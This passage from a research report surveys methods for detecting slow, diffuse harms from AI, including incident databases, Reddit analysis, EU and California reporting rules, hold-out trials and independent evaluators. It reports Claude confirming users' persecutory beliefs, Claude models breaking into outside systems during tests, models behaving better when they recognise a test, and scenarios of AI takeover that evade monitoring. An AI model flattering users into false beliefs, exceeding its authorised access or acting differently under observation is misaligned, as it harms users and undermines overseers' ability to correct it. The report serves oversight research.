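Database entries rose sixfold, but harmful conversations rose by an estimated two thirds or so, and the estimated risk per conversation nearly halved. The framework classifies this pattern as "mitigating", although total harm grew. After allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, it assigns a 59% probability to that label and a 10% probability to the opposite conclusion, that the risk per conversation rose.

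The estimates depend heavily on figures from OpenAI. The company reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the calculation applies that percentage to every chatbot in both years. The rates of harmful responses come from OpenAI's tests on especially challenging conversations, so they probably overstate how often chatbots respond badly in ordinary ones.

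A bad response occurs in the same conversation as the exposure, but some harms appear later, and comparing their cases with users from the same year can be misleading. Suppose a product's risk never changes and its harm takes two years to appear. It has 1 million new users in its first year, 3 million in its second, and 9 million in each of the next three. The cases in year three come from the first year's 1 million users, those in year four from the second year's 3 million, and those in year five from the third year's 9 million. Cases per new user would be one-ninth of the true rate in year three, then triple in year four and again in year five, although the risk had not changed.

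An analyst could correct this by dividing the cases by the number of users two years earlier, but only if they knew the latency. The framework is also meant for harms people have already thought of, and it recommends surveys and company data for harms too diffuse or private to report.

### A test against complete records

Public health agencies often have to act on incomplete data, partly by judging which phase an outbreak has reached. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes six phases for each type of AI harm. At first there is no evidence that the harm has occurred, then it occurs rarely, then it expands rapidly. After that it may be widespread without effective controls, widespread with them, or rare because the controls work. The paper's statistical method is meant to correct for reporting delays, growing use and bursts of media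 attention.

They tested it on self-driving cars because California requires companies testing them to report collisions within ten days. Monthly incident counts in the AI Incident Database had a correlation of only 0.12 with collision counts in the state's records, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The technology was in the same phase in both sources in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

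The mismatch arises partly because the database includes crashes outside California and omits many minor ones inside it. Still, a crash is sudden, visible and easy to connect with the car. If counts based on news coverage are a poor guide even to crashes, they are unlikely to be a good guide to loneliness or fading skills.

Abraham and colleagues concluded that experts should decide the phase, using the statistics as one source of evidence. Deepfakes have no official count, so they had to estimate exposure from the popularity of face-swapping software on GitHub. That popularity measures interest among programmers better than use by criminals.

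A late harm would stay in the first phase, with no evidence that it had occurred, throughout its latency period. It could then reach the stage of rapid expansion even if the company had already withdrawn the product, because earlier exposure would still be causing new cases. A diffuse harm might never leave the first phase.

### What people post about AI

People complain online about many things that no newspaper covers. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found about 575,000 that appeared to describe harm from AI. When 50 of these posts were checked, 70% did describe such harm, which suggests the true number is closer to 400,000. The model also sorted the harms into 12 broad categories. Frustration with the product appeared in 45% of the posts, false or inaccurate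 output in 16%, and psychological distress in 14%.

Rowe and colleagues' search found about 8,500 posts expressing grief over the loss or alteration of an AI companion. These posts surged in August 2025, when OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired the model permanently. The researchers could see the effect within days. The search also found posts about addiction and dependence, which incident databases often miss because they involve no sudden event.

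A person has to connect a harm with AI before they can post about it as an AI harm. Rowe and colleagues told the language model to exclude posts that did not explicitly mention an AI tool. If someone wrote that they had grown apart from their friends over the past year but didn't mention an AI tool, their post would not be counted. Spontaneous reports of drug reactions have the same weakness. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that people struggle to trace broad social harms to particular AI systems. More than 70% of the posts concerned harm to the writer.

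People can also wrongly link a harm to AI, or worry about a harm that never happens. The collection includes fears as well as experiences, and Rowe and colleagues have not tested whether the fears predict later harm. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so the posts are a poor guide to how common a harm is in the wider population.

### What the law requires companies to report

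A company may know about harms that never reach the news or Reddit. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* summarises the European Commission's draft guidance, which covers death, serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, says that damage to health includes mental as well as physical harm, and that providers usually have 15 days to report, but only 10 for a death and two for serious disruption of infrastructure.

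Several kinds of slow harm fall outside these rules:

- Loss of skill is not on the list. If a doctor who has relied on AI for years misses a tumour while working without it, the patient suffers serious harm, but the AI was switched off at the time.
- Mild loneliness or a slightly distorted view of other people is not serious enough in any one person.
- A small rise in a common illness produces cases that are serious, but a provider has to report a case only when AI at least probably caused it. If a system caused 10,000 extra cases of severe depression among 100 million users, the provider might never have to report one.

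Systematic bias is different, because discrimination can violate fundamental rights even when each decision looks ordinary. The bias could count as a serious incident once somebody has compared enough decisions to find it.

The high-risk category mainly covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Ordinary chatbots and companion apps usually fall outside it, although providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents under a separate rule.

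Article 72 is better suited to slow harms because it requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their products perform after release, whether or not an incident has occurred. The classification framework notes that the law does not specify how to analyse the data. The Commission must publish guidance on companies' monitoring plans, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). How well this works will depend largely on whether companies also monitor the people who use their systems. In the Polish colonoscopy study, data on the AI's accuracy would not have shown that doctors were finding fewer growths when they worked without it.

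The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for uses such as hiring. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. It is less clear whether the delay covers Articles 72 and 73. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay applies to Chapter III of the Act, which contains neither article. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists both as having applied since 2 August 2026 to AI in some regulated products, which is hard to reconcile with a 2028 date for the rules that make those products high-risk.

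Orrick adds that the delayed requirements will apply to hiring tools and similar systems on sale before December 2027 only if somebody substantially modifies them afterwards. If a tool went on sale in 2026 and its harm took three years to appear, its provider might still be exempt from those requirements when the first cases emerged.

#### California's threshold

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or sooner if there is imminent danger of death or injury. Such incidents include a catastrophic risk that has come true and a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

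SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes nearly every slow harm. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the definition requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve certain dangers, such as help with making weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes committed by an AI system on its own, or loss of control. If a chatbot contributed to 1,000 suicides over five years, one at a time, the total would far exceed the threshold, but there would be no single incident to report.

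Members of the public can also submit reports, but outsiders cannot obtain them through records requests. CalMatters (2025) reports that the state will publish a summary from 2027. Researchers looking for patterns across individual cases would therefore have little data.

### What Claude's conversation records show

Usage records avoid some of these problems because they include people who never complain. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic.

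They looked for conversations that could disempower users by giving them false beliefs, replacing their moral judgement with Claude's, or leading them to hand over important personal decisions. To protect privacy, they used language models to read the conversations. One model removed irrelevant material, such as routine technical work. A stronger model then rated each of these three risks as absent, mild, moderate or severe, and wrote anonymous summaries of common patterns.

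Of the three severe risks, the risk of false beliefs was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. In them, Claude typically confirmed what users already suspected, for instance that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Moderate or severe risk of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

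The exact rates are uncertain because severe cases are rare. Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings, but a "moderate" conversation rated "severe" would count as agreement by that measure. If the model wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%.

The researchers also looked for signs that the risk had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. Most still held the belief. In another 0.018%, users had acted on Claude's suggestions, often by sending a message it had written, and then expressed regret. Sharma and colleagues consider these rates lower bounds, because people may never return to tell Claude what happened.

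#### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025 to see whether users liked such exchanges. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average, for all three kinds of risk. This is evidence that a real product has the same problem as the training experiments, where people gave good ratings before they knew the consequences.

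The ratings do not prove that users were harmed, since some people may want firm advice and benefit from it. But training on such ratings could still make the pattern more common. In the researchers' tests, a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher.

Risky conversations also made up a growing share of rated conversations, especially after May 2025. The new models Anthropic released that month may explain the increase, but different people may also have started leaving ratings, or users may have come to trust Claude more. It isn't possible to tell from the records which explanation is right.

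#### Life after the conversation

Conversation records are unusually good evidence of exposure, because a company can know which version of a model someone used, when they used it and every word it wrote. Drug researchers often know only that a patient collected some tablets. But an insurer's records may include the patient's later heart attack, while a chatbot company usually learns what happened to a user only if the user mentions it.

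If Claude tells a woman that her partner is manipulative and that she should leave him, the record of the conversation does not show whether Claude was right about him, whether she left, or whether she was happier a year later. The conversation could have helped her escape an abusive relationship or ended a good one. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured the potential for disempowerment rather than harm itself.

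Privacy rules also limited Sharma and colleagues to one conversation at a time. They could not have detected the pattern Li, Jiang and Liu imagined, in which many reasonable replies over many sessions gradually persuade someone that other people cannot be trusted. A company could look for it by linking each user's conversations, though that would reduce privacy somewhat. Even then, loss of skill would be hard to see, because someone who can no longer write a report alone may simply ask for more reports. Sharma and colleagues did not count loss of skill as disempowerment unless it affected people's ability to see the world accurately or act on their values.

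Usage records also leave out people who do not use the product. People believed that intelligence agencies were following them long before chatbots existed, and some who believe this now discuss it with Claude. The records can show how often Claude agrees with them, but not whether such beliefs have become more common or whether these users would have recovered sooner without Claude.

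## Monitoring that could catch slow harms from AI

A chatbot company's records end when the user closes the app, so catching a slow harm usually requires arranging in advance to measure what happens to people later. The best method depends on the harm. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Harm | Best instrument | Who could run it | Time needed | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
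| A rare, distinctive outcome, such as an unusual kind of delusion | Pooled reports, then a case-control study | A health agency or an independent reporting centre | The latency, plus one or two years | Cases that nobody connects with AI |
| A small rise in a common outcome, such as depression | Random staggered release with a hold-out group, linked to health records | An AI company together with a health agency | The latency, plus about a year | Harm that takes longer than the hold-out lasts, and harm to people who don't use the product |
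| Gradual loss of skill | Regular tests without AI, with a hold-out group | Employers, professional bodies and schools | Two to five years | Skills that nobody tests |
| Change across a whole society, such as declining trust | Comparisons of places that adopted AI at different times | Statistics offices and universities | Five to twenty years | Changes that reach every place at once |
| Damage that stays hidden until it is irreversible | No outcome measure works, so experts have to judge the system before release | Developers, outside assessors and regulators | Weeks or months, before release | Dangers that nobody has thought of |

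### How the instruments would work

An exposure record for an AI product would show which version a person used, on which dates and for how long. AI companies can easily keep such records, but insurers, employers and schools hold most of the data on outcomes. The insurers in Sentinel hold both kinds of data. For AI products, somebody would have to match one organisation's users with another's patients or students, which a trusted third party could do using scrambled identifiers.

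Old records also let people investigate suspicions that arise later. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The next month, staff assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found some that the first search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. The transcripts came from tests and training, not from customers, but the same principle applies to customer records. If Anthropic had deleted the transcripts after six months, nobody could have found the January incident in August.

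A hold-out group is a set of people, ideally picked at random, to whom a company deliberately gives a product late or not at all. By the earlier calculation, detecting a rise in depression from 10% to 10.5% could take 230,000 people per group, but that is only 0.23% of 100 million users. Keeping them without the product for long enough is harder than finding enough people. Software companies often release an update to a few users first to catch crashes, but if the other users wait only two weeks, comparing the groups can't detect a harm that takes a year to appear.

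Deactivation trials, like the one in which people gave up AI assistants for two weeks, don't need a comparison group of people who have never used AI. Researchers could repeat them every year with a new random sample of users. If giving up AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations one year and 0.20 the next, researchers would have reason to suspect that the harm was growing, although the users and the products would also have changed. The trials would still miss damage that persists after people stop using AI.

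Fixing the follow-up in advance means publishing, before release, what researchers will measure, for how long, and what result will lead to action. This is rare even in medicine. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. They propose that hospitals treat monitoring as a choice between two hypotheses:

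- acceptable: performance at release − performance now ≤ τ
- unacceptable: performance at release − performance now > τ

Here τ (tau) is the largest drop the hospital will tolerate, which it chooses beforehand. Dolin and colleagues wrote this test for software that makes medical predictions, and they warn that the true diagnoses needed to score those predictions often arrive late or never. To catch slow harms, the hospital would also have to apply the test to its doctors' unaided work, where the Polish colonoscopy study found a decline.

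Researchers could shorten the wait by using an early surrogate outcome, a measure meant to predict the later harm. For example, they might plant errors in an assistant's answers and count how many its users catch after three months, hoping that this predicts how well those users will work without AI after two years. As with surrogate outcomes in drug trials, researchers would first have to check in a full-length study whether the early measure predicts the later one.

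Limiting adoption reduces the damage done before a harm becomes visible. In the earlier example of an illness with a three-year latency, keeping use at 1 million people until the first cases appeared would have cut unavoidable cases from 64,000 to about 1,000. A milder rule would let the number of users double no more than once per latency period, which would leave about two unavoidable cases for each visible one instead of 64. Either rule would keep a useful product from people it could have helped, which was Wildavsky's objection to demanding safety in advance. Governments could probably impose limits more easily in schools and hospitals, where they already approve or buy much of what people use, than on a general chatbot with foreign competitors.

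### A worked example: accountants and their assistant

Suppose an accounting firm plans to give its staff an AI assistant that checks company accounts, and wants to know whether the staff will become worse at checking accounts themselves. Before the release, the firm and an outside research team publish a plan.

The outcome measure is a 90-minute test in which accountants, working without AI, look for errors that researchers have planted in a set of accounts. Everyone takes it before the AI assistant is introduced and every six months afterwards, with new accounts each time. The markers don't know who has been using the assistant. A second score is the number of errors people catch in the assistant's work, because a firm that never switches its AI off still needs staff who notice its mistakes.

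The researchers randomly assign half of the staff to get the assistant immediately and the other half, the hold-out group, to get it after two years. The smallest loss they want to detect is 0.2 standard deviations, which would move an average accountant to about the 42nd percentile. To have an 80% chance of detecting it under the stopping rule below, they need 454 people per group. If a fifth of the hold-out group use another assistant anyway, the difference between the groups shrinks to 0.16, and they need 709 per group. If a quarter of the staff also leave within two years, the trial has to start with 945 per group, or 1,890 people in total. Smaller firms could run the trial jointly.

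The stopping rule has to allow for repeated checking. If the researchers tested for a difference four times and accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, the overall risk could reach about 19%. They therefore divide a total risk of 5% across the four tests and keep most of it for the last, when a gradual loss should be largest.

| Time of test | Risk of a false alarm | Gap that triggers action, in standard deviations |
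|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.5% | 0.13 |
| 12 months | 0.5% | 0.14 |
| 18 months | 1% | 0.13 |
| 24 months | 3% | 0.12 |

If the assistant group falls behind by more than the listed gap at any test, the firm stops giving the assistant to more people and requires existing users to do some accounts unaided every week. After two years, the firm gives everyone the assistant only if the 95% confidence interval for the gap excludes a loss of 0.16 or more. If the assistant does no damage, the trial has about an 85% chance of meeting that standard. If the result is inconclusive, the firm continues the hold-out for another year.

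At the end of the second year, the assistant group works without AI for two weeks, and then both groups take another version of the test. If the gap has closed, the assistant group had probably got out of the habit of concentrating, which is one explanation for the Polish results. If the gap remains, they have probably lost some skill.

The firm will almost certainly change the underlying model during the trial, so the result will apply to the policy of giving staff an up-to-date assistant, not to any particular model. That policy is what the firm has to decide on. Beginners need to be analyzed separately, and in sufficient numbers, because harm to them would appear as slower improvement instead of decline.

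The testing would take about 14,500 hours, roughly what eight people work in a year. A bigger drawback may be that half of the staff would go without a useful tool for two years. The trial could also miss a slow loss. An accountant who lost 0.02 standard deviations a year would take a decade to lose 0.2, so the two-year result would look reassuring.

### Three proposals

#### Pooling individual reports

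In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026, first posted June 2025) propose letting anyone affected by a particular AI system report a bad experience. The developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body would decide beforehand what pattern of reports would lead to action, and would combine the reports over time.

In one version, for finding discrimination in bank loans, the organisation updates a statistical test as reports arrive. It investigates when one group of applicants files more reports than fair treatment would plausibly produce. The test limits the overall risk of a false alarm however long the reporting continues. The accounting trial limits the same kind of risk by dividing up its 5%.

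The proposal would help with slow harms because friends and relatives could report, and they may notice a change that the user does not. Reports could also describe weeks of conversation instead of one bad answer.

Dai and colleagues compare two problems from the spring of 2025 to show why combining reports matters. Complaints about GPT-4o's flattery spread on Twitter, where likes and reposts showed how many people agreed, and OpenAI withdrew the update. That spring, people on Reddit also described "spiritual delusions" that had developed over weeks of talking to ChatGPT, but no comparably decisive action followed at the time. The delusions were probably harder to fix. Dai and colleagues suspect that the response was also weaker because Reddit presented them as individual stories, though this is a guess based on two cases.

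Pooled reports would help detect rare, striking harms such as these delusions. They would do little to detect fading skills or a slight rise in depression, for the same reason that drug reports do little to detect heart attacks caused by a drug. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the reports would be one-sided, that people may not bother to submit them, and that a developer could ignore the results.

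#### California's reporting system

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, recommends a government-run system for reporting harm, mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. It suggests starting with a narrow list of harms, because other reporting systems have collected so many minor reports that the important ones were hard to find. Officials would review the reports regularly and extend the list when new risks appeared.

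A narrow list is sensible for a new agency with few staff, but it would probably leave out slow harms, and an agency can't learn from reports it doesn't collect. Another suggestion would make this worse by allowing exemptions from mandatory reporting for developers who tested a model sufficiently before release and published a summary. An exemption might work for faults that appear in testing, but no test before release can show what three years of use does to people.

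Bommasani and colleagues write that reporting complements randomised trials and large studies but can't replace them. They also note that people under-report even when the law requires them to report.

They also discuss applying stricter rules to models with many users, which would focus attention on the products that could do the most diffuse harm. But they point out that nobody knows how many users a model will have until after its release. By then it may be too late to create a hold-out group. A rule about hold-outs would have to use a forecast of user numbers, or apply while a product was still spreading.

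#### Monitoring by stage of life

Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, address slow harms most directly. They argue that developers test AI as if every user were a typical adult, although children, students and older people are vulnerable in different ways. They divide life into six stages and list five factors that affect how easily AI can hurt someone, such as whether the person is still learning a skill and how likely AI is to replace human company.

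Independent evaluators would then work in three tiers. In the first, simulated users of different ages would test a system continuously. In the second, specialists such as child psychologists and experts on ageing would examine the problems found in the simulations. In the third, evaluators would monitor real use against a separate baseline for each age group, because long sessions might be harmless for adults but a sign of dependence in teenagers.

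Williams and Scurrell propose measuring, among other things, how well young adults perform tasks without AI over time, which is the outcome in the accounting trial, and how much of people's social contact is with AI. Few other proposals name outcomes as relevant to slow harm. But Williams and Scurrell specify no group sizes, length of follow-up or hold-out group, and they admit that it remains difficult to separate harm by AI from other influences. They add that age groups may differ because they grew up with different technology, not because of age itself.

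Their rule for passing on concerns is also poorly suited to diffuse harm. A single severe incident involving a vulnerable person would trigger it, while a large number of milder events might not. Elsewhere in the paper, they recommend that regulators add up minor signals to detect accumulating harm, which is a better rule for catching diffuse harm.

One proposed measure of a monitoring scheme is its coverage, meaning the share of combinations of life stage and vulnerability that have a test, a baseline and a threshold for action. A combination could count as covered even if its test included just 50 people and could detect only enormous effects. Specifying a required sample size and length of follow-up for each combination would largely fix this.

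### Obstacles peculiar to AI

Companies replace models within months, so a three-year study of one model would describe a product no longer in use. Researchers can instead follow the same people through successive versions and record who used which. METR has dealt with a similar problem in its work on dangerous behaviour by AI systems. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses companies instead of single models, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated. Companies could also store retired models, so that if a harm appeared in 2029 among people who had started using a chatbot in 2026, researchers could test the old version for the behaviour responsible.

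People who have never used AI are becoming harder to find, and they probably differ from users in other ways. Researchers will still be able to compare kinds of use. For example, a company could withhold one feature, such as memory of past conversations, from a random group of users. That would show how the feature affects people, but not how AI as a whole does. Measuring people before they start using AI is more urgent, because nobody will be able to test later how well today's students wrote before they relied on it.

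Privacy constrains this monitoring, because detecting slow harms requires long records about identifiable people. For questions about skill or depression, the record of AI use can be limited to which versions people used, when, and how much. Bad advice that builds up over many conversations is harder to study, because researchers have to read the conversations. They could ask volunteers to share them, although people with the most troubling conversations might be the least willing.

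The companies that hold the data may lose money if a study finds harm. Independent groups have less reason to ignore harm, but they often depend on short-term grants. Dai and colleagues mention UberCheats, a browser extension for checking up on Uber, which researchers once praised but which no longer exists. They also describe a project in which Mozilla collected volunteers' reports of YouTube recommendations they regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether the findings had led it to change its algorithm. A legal duty to share exposure records with public researchers would help, provided that someone funded the research for long enough.

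Models may behave better when they recognise a test than they do in ordinary use, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this problem among its own limitations. The problem affects measurements of the model much more than measurements of its users.

### What outside checkers can establish

Outsiders have recently gained much more access to AI companies. Their work so far concerns AI systems that might deliberately cause a catastrophe, not slow harms such as loneliness or lost skills, but it shows what an independent check can add.

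In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. They thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

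The reviewers thus established how well the evidence supported the company's conclusion, but not that the models were safe. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review, though it did neither.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced better terms that month. Six METR staff received access similar to an employee's, and the company gave up its veto over what they publish but kept the right to make narrow redactions. Under these terms, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic redacted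 most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine human control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but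 argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Apollo, for example, can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

Assessors with this kind of access cannot observe a three-year harm in six weeks or four months, but they could check that a company had kept its exposure records, left the hold-out group alone and published the outcome it promised to measure. These checks are simpler than determining whether a model is secretly misaligned. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it may be premature to talk of "verifying" or "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI, because researchers have no settled way to measure it.

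### Harms that monitoring would catch too late

Monitoring outcomes can prevent lasting damage only if

latency + time to recognise the harm + time to correct it < time until the damage is permanent

The accounting trial probably meets this condition. It takes two years to detect a loss, the firm could change its working practices within months, and experienced staff can relearn a skill. If a whole profession stopped training people to work without AI, the last people able to teach the old methods might not retire for a couple of decades, which is long enough for monitoring to help if it starts soon.

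Monitoring that waits for harmful outcomes can't catch an AI takeover in time. If a system behaved well until it could seize control, the seizure would be the first harmful outcome, and nobody would be able to correct it. Evaluators might catch earlier warning signs, such as a model deceiving its testers, but they would have to judge the system's behaviour instead of waiting for its effects.

Monitoring is less certain to catch gradual disempowerment. Surveys could show people losing income or political influence, and countries that adopted AI slowly might provide a comparison for a while. But if competition made every country adopt AI at about the same speed, that comparison would disappear. By the time the trend was undeniable, people might also have lost the bargaining power they needed to reverse it.

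Some harms would be permanent for the first people exposed even if society could recover. If relying on AI at the age of six affected how people reasoned at 25, researchers would need about 19 years to see it. Children born later would benefit from the discovery, but it would come too late for the first generation, as it did for the DES daughters. An early surrogate measure might shorten the wait, but nobody could yet have checked whether it predicts reasoning at 25.

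For all these harms, people have to decide before release, using evidence about how a system works and what its training rewards. Process supervision, which rates a model's actions instead of their results, also requires people to predict which actions will cause harm. When they can't predict this well, choices that are easy to reverse are worth some sacrifice. One such choice is to teach young children to read and write without AI first.

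The METR review shows how weak such judgement still is. Its reassurance rested mostly on what the models could not do, and that argument weakens as companies build more capable models. The timing of the judgement also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model, shortly before public release, comes too late for some of the worst risks, because the company may already have been using the model internally for months.
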